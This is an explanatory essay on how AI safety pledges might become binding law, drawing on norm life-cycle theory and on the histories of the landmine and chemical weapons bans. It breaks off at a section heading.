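# How AI safety norms might move from voluntary pledges to binding law

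## How norms spread among states and become law

A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor, such as states, companies or doctors. AI safety norms concern the companies that build AI and the governments that oversee them. One example would be a shared expectation that companies test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Companies and governments have made many promises about AI safety since 2023, and legislators have turned a few into legal duties.

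Scholars of international politics have long studied how promises become law, mostly in fields such as weapons and human rights. Much of this work starts from a model that Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) proposed in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. In it, campaigners first persuade a few states to adopt a new norm. If enough states join, adoption speeds up, and eventually governments follow the norm without thinking about it. By the time Jurkovich (2019) reviewed the field in *What Isn’t a Norm?*, other works had cited Finnemore and Sikkink's article more than 7,900 times.

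### Norms, pledges and laws

According to Jurkovich, a norm consists of a particular actor, a particular action, and a sense that the actor ought to perform it. A community also has to share the expectation, since one person's conviction is only a belief. Without a particular actor, the expectation is a moral principle. A whole society may agree that nobody should have to live on the streets, but when people sleep rough, no particular actor has broken that principle, so there is nobody to shame. "AI should be safe" is also a principle. "A company ought to test its models before release" at least has the form of a norm, because an observer could name a company that failed to do it.

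Governments often prefer principles to norms because, as Finnemore (2017) pointed out in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, a principle lets the parties stay vague about who owes what, while a norm invites others to hold them to account. Agreement on a norm is therefore harder to reach but more valuable.

A voluntary pledge is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. Pledges can help a norm develop, but a pledge shows little about whether anyone else expects the promised conduct or will object if it doesn't happen. In April 2017, forty-one donors, most of them states, pledged six billion dollars for humanitarian aid in Syria. States frequently fail to pay such pledges, and Jurkovich doubts that other states impose consequences on them for it. Such giving may be what philosophers call supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to leave undone.

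Binding law means a statute, regulation or treaty in force that creates legal duties for those it covers. Codification means writing an existing pledge or practice into binding law. Laws and norms often occur together, but either can exist without the other. American law forbids streaming films without paying for them, but in Jurkovich's college dormitory nobody thought less of the students who did it. Programmers hold strong shared views about what makes good software, but as Finnemore noted, those views have little or no legal standing.

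### Signing, ratifying and entry into force

Much of the binding law between states takes the form of treaties. Some treaties bind a state as soon as its representative signs, but most of the important ones also require ratification. For these, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a signature only expresses a willingness to continue the process. But under Article 18 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a signatory must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

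A state consents to be bound by a treaty by ratifying it. The time between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs to carry out the treaty. If the treaty allows it, a state that never signed can accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

A treaty may not bind a state as soon as that state ratifies it. Treaties among many states commonly need a set number of ratifications before they enter into force, and some also require ratification by certain kinds of state or add a waiting period. Once in force, a treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties was adopted at a conference on 22 May 1969 and opened for signature the next day, but it did not enter into force until 27 January 1980.

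Many international texts are not legally binding because their drafters did not want them to be. According to the United Nations guide, governments often choose the title "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations, as they did in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Such texts can still become binding later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not meant to bind anyone in 1948, but some of its provisions gained legal force as customary law, the rules that states come to accept as binding through long practice.

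### The three stages

The first stage, norm emergence, depends on norm entrepreneurs, the people or groups who campaign to establish the norm. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Their work led to the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain such people's motives without empathy, altruism and belief in an ideal. But entrepreneurs also persuade others to see their own interests differently. The Red Cross, for example, argued that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning.

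At this stage campaigners rely on persuasion because they can rarely force a powerful state to do anything. They need an organisation to work from, access to journalists and officials, and a way of describing the problem that catches on. They also start at a disadvantage because an older idea of proper conduct is already established. Suffragettes broke windows, refused to pay taxes and went on hunger strike partly because acting appropriately meant accepting the rules they wanted to change.

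The second stage, the norm cascade, begins when a norm has gathered enough support to reach a tipping point. Before that point, governments mostly adopt the norm because a movement at home pushes them to, but after it they begin to adopt it without that pressure. The main actors are states that have already joined, international organisations and networks of campaigners. They socialise other governments by praising those that conform and censuring those that do not, sometimes with sanctions or rewards as well. The Red Cross continued in this role after the first Geneva Convention, teaching the rules to soldiers and publicising violations.

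A government that opposed a norm might give way to this pressure for the sake of legitimacy, conformity or esteem. A state with a reputation as a rogue loses the trust of other states, and its own citizens judge it partly by what foreigners say about it. Governments also want to show that they belong to the group, and leaders like to think well of themselves and have others think well of them. The evidence for conformity and esteem comes largely from psychology, including experiments in which people said things that were wrong rather than contradict a group. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that it is difficult to generalise from individuals to states, but their argument requires only that enough states have changed their conduct to change the idea of a normal state, or a liberal one.

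Internalisation is the third stage, in which actors follow the norm without debating it. Few governments now discuss whether women should vote, for example. Much of this happens through professional training. Doctors, soldiers, lawyers and economists learn what their profession values and bring those values into ministries and international bodies. Training can also keep a norm out. Economists at the World Bank resisted standards on poverty and basic needs whose costs and benefits they could not quantify. Habit is the other mechanism. People who work together on technical tasks for long enough come to trust one another, and a procedural change that nobody saw as moral can eventually change what they consider normal.

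States can codify a norm at different points in this sequence. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that, in most cases, states must write a norm into international rules before it can reach a tipping point, because the rules define what counts as a violation and how others should respond. But women's suffrage spread rapidly among states without such rules.

### Women's suffrage and the tipping point

The suffrage case is also the model's main numerical evidence. Finnemore and Sikkink date the start of the campaign to the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, in the United States, and an international suffrage association followed in 1904. By 1930 twenty states had given women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, many without such pressure. The rate rose from about one state every four years to more than two a year.

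In *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997), Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan studied the adoption of women's suffrage in 133 countries between 1890 and 1990. They found that national politics and organisations mattered less as the century went on, while international links mattered more. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote, ten to twenty years ahead of great powers such as Britain and the United States.

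Adoption did speed up, but peer pressure explains only some of it, because not all of the later adopters were imitating other states. In *Women & the Vote*, Teele (2020) sorted countries by how they enfranchised women. In 28 percent of them, a conqueror or colonial power imposed the reform. Any of these cases that fall between 1930 and 1950 look like part of a cascade, since there was no domestic pressure, but the cause was coercion. Another 15 percent enfranchised all citizens at once, which fits the model better, because one would expect it once votes for women had become part of the standard idea of a state. The largest group, 44 percent, enfranchised women gradually, after some of the men. Teele finds that politicians in these countries who faced competition backed reform when they thought women would vote for their party.

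Finnemore and Sikkink draw two hypotheses about tipping from cases like this, and call both tentative. The first is a rule of thumb that a norm rarely tips before one third of the states in the system have adopted it. Twenty states were about a third of the total in 1930, and about sixty, also roughly a third, backed a ban on landmines in May 1997, shortly before that norm spread. A norm can pass this threshold and still stall. Finnemore and Sikkink also calculated both fractions afterwards, when they knew that each norm had spread.

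The second hypothesis is that it matters which states adopt a norm. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its aim without that state. A country that neither makes nor uses a weapon adds little by renouncing it. States can also be critical because of their moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to join, and the United States stayed out of the landmine treaty. Petrova, who has studied the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, goes further and argues that some norms spread because great powers oppose them. If she is right, a powerful state's refusal need not make a norm less likely to spread. The refusal may still make the norm less likely to achieve anything if that state owns most of what the norm is meant to control.

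Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest that the date a treaty enters into force may roughly mark when a critical mass exists, since entry into force requires a set number of ratifications. But negotiators choose that number, and a low one would put a treaty into force well before most states cared about it.

The two authors acknowledge that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and no criteria for specifying in advance where or when they will, so this account is not a forecast. An observer in 1925 would have seen a campaign more than seventy-five years old and no sure sign of what would happen next.

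### Conditions that help a norm

In 1998, Finnemore and Sikkink collected ideas from the literature about which norms succeed and presented them as hypotheses for others to test.

- States in need of legitimacy adopt norms more readily. A government may be weak at home or unsure of its standing abroad. One scholar they cite, Amy Gurowitz, explained Japan's greater openness than Germany's to international norms on refugees by its insecurity about its role as a political leader.
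- It helps if the early backers are prominent, meaning that other states see them as successful and want to resemble them. Nearly all the leaders on women's suffrage were Western states.
- A clear and specific rule does better than a complicated one. So does a norm that has already survived some challenges, or one that makes a claim about all people everywhere.
- Norms against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people travel well, especially when the causal chain between an act and the injury is short. Norms of equal legal opportunity do too. Margaret Keck and Sikkink, who made this argument, used it to explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, run by many of the same people, never tipped. Norms against smoking likewise gained strength when the public learned about the effects of second-hand smoke on bystanders.
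- A new norm gains from its fit with norms that people already accept. The old prohibition on poison, for example, helped to sustain the one on chemical weapons.
- Wars and depressions discredit the ideas of whoever lost or failed, and leave room for others.

They also guessed that norms were spreading faster. Women's suffrage took some eighty years to emerge and another forty to cascade, while the norm against violence towards women went from emergence to cascade in under twenty. Better communications and the growth of international organisations might account for the difference, though two cases are weak evidence of a trend.

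A harder problem with the list is that campaigners can create some of the conditions themselves. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. They changed the name, presented the practice as a form of violence against women, and gained supporters. Because campaigners partly created the norm's fit with existing values, it is hard to judge whether a young norm has the right qualities. Scholars also disagree about whether a norm's content matters much. Richard Price, who studied the chemical weapons taboo, denied that those weapons are any more terrible than others that states still allow.

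### How to tell that a norm exists

A norm is a shared belief, so the evidence for it is always indirect. Researchers want to know whether norms change behaviour, so they cannot use compliance as proof that a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink instead look at what actors say. When a government breaks a rule and feels obliged to explain itself, the explanation is a sign that it recognises the rule. Their example is the United States, which insisted that landmines in Korea were a special case and would have had no need to do so without a norm against the mines.

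Jurkovich disagrees. She argues that verbal justification is neither necessary nor sufficient as evidence of a norm, because people also give moral reasons for good deeds that nobody required of them. A donor to charity will say that giving seemed the right thing to do, though no one would have reproached her for keeping the money. A norm is revealed when failing to comply brings shaming, a loss of reputation or some other social cost.

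Her objection weakens one use of the test more than the other. It counts against treating a company's or government's praise of its own conduct as proof of a norm. It counts much less against the case Finnemore and Sikkink had in mind, an actor excusing a breach, because people seldom make excuses unless they expect criticism. A signing ceremony is therefore poor evidence that a pledge has become a norm. Better evidence is whether an actor that breaks its word has to explain itself and faces some consequence.

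### Objections to the model

Later scholars complained that the life cycle leaves too little room for resistance. It describes entrepreneurs in detail but hardly mentions their opponents, and the word "internalisation" suggests that argument eventually stops. The 1998 article does say that new norms enter contested ground and may not complete the cycle. Finnemore later conceded more, writing that shared beliefs are rarely settled for all time and that each new application of a norm reopens the question of what it requires. She expected this to happen most where technology keeps producing new situations. On this view, dispute is an ordinary part of a norm's life and can leave the norm stronger or weaker.

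Some norms weaken. Over the twentieth century, states largely stopped recognising conquests of territory, but Finnemore thought that events in Crimea had put even that norm in doubt. The norm against torture has also weakened. The United States has ratified the United Nations Convention against Torture, yet Jurkovich cites a 2016 Reuters poll in which 63 percent of Americans said torture was often or sometimes justified and 15 percent said it should never be done. Ten years earlier, Rosemary Foot had argued that the norm was eroding among governments while the law stayed the same. The model's three stages run in only one direction, so it offers little help in predicting decay. It does suggest that one symptom of decay is people debating again what they used to take for granted.

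A norm can also drift without anybody attacking it. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence (2025), in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, distinguish norms from practices, the patterns of action that a community performs more or less without thinking. Either can change without the other. Most outside observers of United Nations peacekeeping see large changes, for example in when troops may use force, while peacekeepers often report continuity. Sometimes the change is accidental, which Bernstein and colleagues call "accidental incompetence". They still think the concept of a norm is worth keeping, partly because practitioners use it to make sense of their work. But their argument implies that the wording of a commitment can stay the same for years while the conduct under it changes substantially.

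The model's most serious weakness for judging a norm in its early years is its choice of cases. Suffrage, the Geneva Convention, the abolition of slavery and the landmine ban all succeeded, and temperance is the only failed campaign that Finnemore and Sikkink discuss as a failure. Researchers who look mainly at successful norms cannot tell whether failed ones had the same features. The temperance case helps somewhat, because many of the same campaigners were working on a different issue, but it is a single comparison. Finnemore wrote in 2017 that failure may be the dominant outcome for new norms. The model's conditions are best read as things to look for, not as a way to estimate a norm's chance of success.

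### From states to companies

The model describes nation-states. Applying it to companies or individual US states extends it to cases on which it was not originally tested.

There are some grounds for applying ideas about state norms to companies. Finnemore and Sikkink took the term "norm cascade" from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote about norms within a society, and they thought the decline of duelling among Southern gentlemen might be relevant to international politics. In a footnote, they mention activists who bypassed governments and pressured companies directly, as in a campaign against McDonald's over its sandwich containers. Finnemore treats firms as full participants in cybersecurity, able to promote norms and be influenced by them. Many firms adopted a voluntary security framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which helped them signal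 their intentions and build trust with governments and in their supply chains.

Other parts of the model transfer badly. The one-third rule comes from a system of sixty or more states, but a third of a small industry might be two or three firms. Companies have reputations to protect, but they also have competitors and shareholders, and the evidence on suffrage doesn't show how much esteem matters under those pressures. American states are a closer match because their legislatures can copy one another. Unlike countries, though, they are subject to a federal government whose laws can override theirs.

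The largest difference is that a state is bound by a treaty only if it agrees to be, whereas a company must obey a statute whether or not it agrees. This is why winning over governments one at a time matters so much in the original model. A single legislature, by contrast, can impose a duty on a whole industry before most of its firms have accepted the norm. Finnemore observes that the coercive power behind domestic law is the main attraction of writing a norm into it, although how much compliance follows depends on the legal system.

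## The ban on landmines

When Finnemore and Sikkink published their model in 1998, the campaign against antipersonnel landmines was its newest example. These mines are small explosives that go off when a person steps on or touches them, and almost every army in the world had used them. In 1994 all states still agreed that the weapon was legal (Rutherford 2000, *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*). In December 1997 most states signed a treaty to ban it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and for about twenty-five years their absence seemed to matter less than one might expect. Since 2025, however, five members on or near Russia's borders have left, and Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty while it is at war.

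### The campaign

Armies used to lay mines mainly to defend positions or steer attackers into their line of fire, so most of the victims were soldiers. From the Vietnam War on, by Rutherford's account, poorly trained forces in long civil wars often laid cheap mines where people lived and farmed. In the 1970s the Red Cross argued that mines harmed soldiers and civilians indiscriminately and caused suffering out of proportion to their military purpose. Governments responded with a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, but the protocol restricted mines only slightly. Officials and journalists then mostly ignored the subject for about ten years.

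Aid groups revived the effort to ban landmines, and several of them founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Some of the founders, such as Handicap International and the Mines Advisory Group, met victims through their work fitting artificial limbs or clearing mines. In 1993 Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published *Landmines: A Deadly Legacy*, which reported that fighters frequently placed mines in areas full of civilians.

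Rutherford cites an estimate that mines killed more than 24,000 people a year, most of them civilians. The US State Department estimated that 59 to 69 million mines were in the ground, while the Norwegian Nobel Committee, which gave the campaign the 1997 Peace Prize, thought there were probably more than a hundred million. Rutherford lists "outrageous landmine statistics" among the campaign's tools, along with victims' stories. But the campaign's case depended mainly on the fact that most victims were civilians, which later counts have supported. In 2025, about 84 percent of recorded casualties were civilians.

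The campaign was also lucky in its timing. A Canadian official central to the negotiations thought arms control diplomats had little else on their agenda in the 1990s. In March 1995 Belgium became the first state to pass a comprehensive domestic ban.

### Getting round the consensus rule

Governments met in Vienna in autumn 1995 and again in Geneva the next spring to review the 1980 convention. They worked by consensus, so any one state could block a decision. According to Global Rift's newsletter article *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the states that used mines most would not agree to a ban. The review ended in May 1996 with modest new limits.

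On 22 April, before the talks ended, Canada told other governments that it would hold a separate meeting for states that wanted to go further. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova, 2019) counts 29 states, or 15 percent of the total, that had called for an immediate ban by then. Fifty states took part in the Ottawa meeting in October, and another 24 sent observers. At the close, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty.

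The new process removed the opponents' veto. Canada had asked participants in its invitation to commit to a legally binding ban at the earliest possible date, so they had already accepted the aim. Delegates negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and decided not to sign when the others refused. Under the old procedure, its objection could have stopped the treaty.

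Support grew quickly in the meantime. Finnemore and Sikkink count about sixty supporting states by May 1997, the figure behind their one-third rule. In June, 97 states endorsed a declaration in Brussels that committed them to the process. Britain and France had preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that also works by consensus, but they changed position in mid-1997. Both produced mines, so Finnemore and Sikkink regarded them as critical states whose support could help set off a cascade.

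Britain's and France's shifts to supporting a ban fit the model only partly. Britain changed its position after the Labour Party, which had promised a ban in its manifesto, won the election of May 1997. France did so after its own government changed a few weeks later. Domestic politics therefore still mattered at the point when, under the model, states should have begun to follow one another without it.

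On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. Finnemore and Sikkink mistakenly wrote that 124 states "ratified" it that month. Canada ratified on the first day, but most of the others only signed. The treaty was to take effect about six months after its fortieth ratification, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. By Rutherford's count, only 101 of the 138 signatories had ratified it even in 2000. The distinction matters for the model because the cascade of late 1997 consisted of promises to join. Most of the legal commitments came later, though still unusually fast. Rutherford calls the treaty the quickest major international agreement ever to enter into force.

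Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. The treaty does not allow reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to exempt itself from part of it.

### Campaigners and images of injury

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price gave campaigners most of the credit for the ban. They collected information on injuries that governments had not gathered and spread it with pictures of amputees, many of them children. They applied to mines the old rule that soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and compared mines to chemical weapons. They also shifted the burden of proof, so that officials had to show why an army needed mines. Rutherford summarises Price as arguing that campaigners took authority over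 the question away from states.

Landmines fit Keck and Sikkink's argument about bodily harm, since they directly injure innocent people. Rutherford adds that frequent and prominent coverage of victims changed how governments described the problem, from a technical matter of military law to a humanitarian emergency. High-profile supporters also helped. The best known was Diana, Princess of Wales, who walked through a minefield in Angola in January 1997.

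Realist scholars, who explain what states do by their interests and power, would say that the signatories gave up a weapon they hardly needed. Rutherford accepts that this may explain who signed, but replies that it cannot explain why governments were considering a ban at all, since no state's interests had put the subject on the agenda. This is a good answer about how the process began, but it does not refute the realists' point about who signed. Pictures of injured children reached Russia and the United States as well as Norway, but only Norway signed.

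### Influence on states outside the treaty

Adam Bower, a political scientist at St Andrews, argued in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2015) that a treaty banning a weapon can influence the strongest military powers even if they don't join it, because its members create expectations that outsiders have to deal with.

Bower's best evidence concerns the United States. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would adopt almost all of the ban, despite long opposition from the military and from politicians. *Entrapping Gulliver* attributes this to "rhetorical entrapment", in which campaigners exploit the tension between a government's words and its actions. American officials kept discussing the humanitarian harm of mines with their critics, and over twenty-five years successive administrations made gradual concessions to reduce the criticism.

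The Trump administration cancelled most of the policy's limits in 2020. The Biden administration restored them in 2022 but approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Bower's mechanism seems real, since it is hard to see why the United States would have changed its policy so much without the treaty. But the concessions were executive decisions, so a later president could undo them without asking Congress or notifying other states.

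### Opposition as a help to the campaign

Petrova explains how the great powers' opposition could help the mine ban spread. Governments wanted to be seen as leaders, and a treaty the superpowers opposed gave smaller states a chance to lead. Campaigners encouraged them by praising those that came forward. She calls this method "naming and praising" and thinks it drove the early wave of support more than imitation of peers or the shaming of states that held back.

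Petrova's *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development* applies the argument to Africa and Latin America. She regards the support of developing states as crucial, though accounts of the treaty tend to credit Canada and the Scandinavian countries. Many of these developing states wanted independence and a higher standing, and American obstruction let them show humanitarian leadership by contrast. In May 1997 African experts held their first continental conference on landmines, where South Africa's deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, spoke.

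Her second case is the ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and later injure people much as mines do. Belgium's senate passed a ban in July 2005, and later that year a new Norwegian government promised to work for an international one. By September 2006 only eight states had shown support for a treaty. At that November's review conference of the same 1980 convention, the number rose to thirty in ten days. Norway then announced separate talks, as Canada had done, and 94 states signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in December 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out again.

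The campaign's press releases illustrate the method. One from May 2008 is titled "Campaigners Call On U.S. to Stop Bullying Negotiators", and another from that September is titled "Africa Continues to Lead the Way on Cluster Bomb Ban".

Petrova's counts of supporting states show how similar the two processes were:

| Step | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| A leading state announces separate talks | 29 (April 1996) | about 30 (November 2006) |
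| First conference | 50 (October 1996) | 46 (February 2007) |
| Declaration before the final negotiations | 97 (June 1997) | 82 (February 2008) |
| Signing ceremony | 122 (December 1997) | 94 (December 2008) |
| New signatures in the next twelve months | 8 | 10 |

On these figures, both norms tipped at about 15 percent of states, half the share Finnemore and Sikkink suggested. The landmine campaign gained just over one state a month between August 1994 and April 1996, and about five a month over the next fourteen months. These rates should be compared with caution, because the early figures are counts of statements and national policies, while the later ones are counts of endorsements and signatures. Petrova also places the tipping point at the moment Canada and Norway announced their talks. The announcement may have mattered more than the number of supporters, because it gave every sympathetic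 government talks to join that no opponent could block.

The second case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it was not independent of the first. *Changing History*, a study of arms control since the Cold War, traces how new standards of good policy made later treaties on cluster munitions and arms transfers easier to reach. Diplomats and campaigners in 2007 knew that the Ottawa method had worked, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have since tried to copy it. Because the great powers opposed both bans, the two cases don't show what would have happened if those powers had been indifferent. Petrova has tried to deal with this by comparing how fast states ratified these treaties and others, including the statute of the International Criminal Court.

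Still, her account explains the speed better than Price's or Bower's. Between 1995 and 1997, governments became able to join a process led by states like themselves, while mines' military value and the injuries they caused changed little. Bower writes mainly about what happened after the treaty existed.

### The withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they would leave the mine ban treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five cited their security after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, and the last of the five withdrawals, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. No state had left the treaty before. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

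Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way, because if a state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual report, called this unlawful. UN News (2025) reported that the same edition contained indications of new mine use by Ukraine in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines on a large scale, which Ukraine's foreign ministry says gives the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage".

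The drafters presumably wanted to stop members from dropping the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But the rule also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. This may partly explain why five countries that were not at war left within a few months of one another.

The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, published on 24 November, recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other explosives left from war. The Mines Advisory Group's summary, *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), describes this as a 10 percent rise on 2024 and the highest total since 2020. Half of the victims were children. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) lists Myanmar, with 1,891 casualties, and Syria, with 1,602, as the worst-affected countries. Landmine Monitor also found new use of antipersonnel mines by Russia,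 Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in twelve other countries.

These casualties provide almost no evidence about the consequences of the withdrawals, which had barely begun to take effect when the year ended. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty. In Syria, people were returning to land that was already mined, following the fall of the Assad government. The 2025 total is also far below the 24,000 deaths a year that campaigners cited in the 1990s, but the comparison is loose because the older figure was an estimate and the new one counts only recorded cases.

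### Critical states and their neighbours

The withdrawals qualify Finnemore and Sikkink's point that not every critical state has to join. A norm can spread without a critical state as long as that state's refusal does little harm to the members. Russia's decision to keep its mines made no practical difference to Canada or Norway in 1997. After 2022, however, the treaty denied Finland a cheap way to slow an invasion along a very long border, while Russia, the likely invader, was under no such restriction.

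The same point limits Petrova's argument. American opposition helped the campaign because it gave distant governments a low-risk way to show independence. Russia also opposed the ban, but after 2022 its neighbours had more reason to worry about their defences than to seek prestige from a humanitarian treaty.

All five countries that left had joined after the first wave of members. Lithuania ratified in 2003, Estonia and Latvia acceded over the next two years, and Finland and Poland became full members only in 2012. In Finnemore and Sikkink's model, late joiners are more likely to have followed other states than to have responded to a domestic movement, so their commitment might be weaker. But these countries may have both joined late and left because they border Russia. With only five cases, all from one region, it isn't possible to tell the two explanations apart.

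The way the five states left the treaty is also evidence about the norm. They gave formal notice and public reasons, as one would expect of governments that still recognised the rule. Ukraine claimed a legal right to suspend the treaty instead of ignoring it. Campaigners' protests included hanging a banner from Broken Chair, a monument to landmine victims outside the United Nations in Geneva. Finnemore and Sikkink treat excuses as a sign of a norm, and by that test the ban still existed for all six states. But it was no longer internalised, because their governments were again debating whether mines were acceptable and had decided that sometimes they were.

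### The case that the norm survives

Most members have stayed in the treaty. Before the exits took effect, Landmine Monitor described it as "stronger than ever in numbers", with 166 members. Five countries then left and Lebanon joined, leaving 162 members, more than four-fifths of the world's countries. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined in 2025, so the treaty gained three members in roughly the same period that it lost five.

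Members also continue to carry out their duties. Global Rift, citing the 2026 Monitor, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines, and that 32 members have cleared every known minefield. Croatia declared that it had finished in March 2026. According to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), clearance teams worldwide cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines. However, the area cleared or released as safe fell that year, and donors are concentrating their money on a few countries at war.

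Membership totals are weak evidence that a norm constrains anyone, because many of the 162 members have no enemy they would want to use mines against. A better test is how members behave when they are fighting. Ukraine failed that test, under extreme pressure. But ten of the twelve countries where the 2026 Monitor found new use by armed groups are members of the treaty, including Colombia, Mali, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Their governments face opponents who lay mines, yet ABC News lists none of them among the states that used mines themselves.

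This is the best evidence that the norm still affects conduct, but it is limited because an army fighting guerrillas has less use for minefields than one that expects tanks and infantry to cross a border. Thailand and Cambodia, both members, may be a harder case. There was evidence of new antipersonnel mines in their border region, but the Monitor could not confirm who laid them.

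## The ban on chemical weapons

The ban on chemical weapons took almost a century, whereas the landmine campaign went from its founding to a signed treaty in five years, without the strongest military powers. Governments renounced one kind of gas shell in 1899, all use of gas in war in 1925, and the weapons themselves in 1993. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the 1993 treaty, under which inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites.

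### Two bans on use

On 29 July 1899, delegates to a peace conference in The Hague agreed not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* bound its parties only in wars with one another, and it lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined the fighting. No army had such projectiles yet. According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter.

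In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, in Belgium. The 1899 Hague Declaration banned only projectiles designed to spread poison gas, so Germany could argue that using cylinders did not violate it. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. The declaration failed to prevent gas warfare, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

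The League of Nations, founded after the war, took up the question slowly. Its military advisers concluded in 1920 that gas was cruel but, if used only against soldiers, no crueler than some other weapons. They also thought that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in war, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025). Many of the wartime gases had commercial uses. Pressure to do more came from the public and from Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who represented South Africa at the League and warned that aircraft would drop poison on cities.

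In 1922, at a naval conference in Washington, the United States persuaded four other powers to sign a treaty that banned poison gas, overruling experts who wanted to protect only cities and civilians. France objected to the treaty's rules on submarines and refused to ratify it, so the ban never took effect.

Three years later the Americans tried again at a League conference on the arms trade in Geneva, proposing to ban exports of poison gas. Countries without a large chemical industry objected that they would then have no gas while their neighbours went on making it. Delegates also had no good way to separate gases for war from chemicals for industry. They decided to ban use instead, and put the Washington wording into a separate protocol, which was extended to bacteriological weapons at Poland's suggestion. The Geneva Protocol entered into force in February 1928, but the arms trade convention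 that the delegates had come to negotiate never did.

The protocol covered every way of using gas in war, but it left states free to make and store gas. The parties made their promise only to one another, and many of them reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy or an enemy's ally used gas first. *Geneva Protocol*, a guide from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls the result a no-first-use agreement. The protocol had no means of verification and implicitly left out civil wars. The United States, which had proposed the ban, did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

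### Explanations for the taboo

Scholars often call the norm against chemical weapons a taboo, because many governments treat the weapons as off limits even where they might be useful. Richard Price thinks the taboo owes a lot to accident. The first ban, in 1899, was easy because nobody had to give up a weapon, and it let delegates in the 1920s believe they were only repeating an old rule. The chemical industry and the armies' gas departments then helped unintentionally by exaggerating the danger of future gas attacks to win tariffs and protect their budgets, especially in Britain and the United States. Opponents of gas made the same frightening claims, and the result was a new push for a ban.

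Much of this fear was about civilians. No army had deliberately gassed them in the First World War, and according to War on the Rocks's summary of Price's account, this contributed to a belief that they would be defenceless against gas.

The new rule could also build on a much older one against poison. A note on the page *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, describes the 1899 text as an application of customary rules against poison and unnecessary suffering. The American advisers at Washington wanted to class gas with "poisoning wells", which would have made its use an offence that soldiers already recognised.

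Zanders's history of the negotiations makes the ban look less accidental. In 1925 the conference's legal committee could not agree that international law already prohibited gas, so delegates who said the protocol restated existing law were making a disputed claim. Small states had a practical reason to want a rule that bound everyone. Cecil, a clear example of a norm entrepreneur, had been pressing the League since 1920. Luck helps explain the protocol's wording, but not why so many governments wanted a ban.

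The rival view is that armies gave up gas because it was not much use to them. Wind can blow it back, and masks and protective suits block much of its effect. It works best on troops who are packed together, stuck in place and unprotected, and armies learned from the First World War to spread out and keep moving. ACOUP's *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), a military history blog post, casts doubt on the story its author learned at school, that civilised nations had simply become too moral for such weapons.

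Price and Tannenwald reply that military experts never agreed that gas was useless, and that armed forces judged it favourably on many occasions.

### The record of use and non-use

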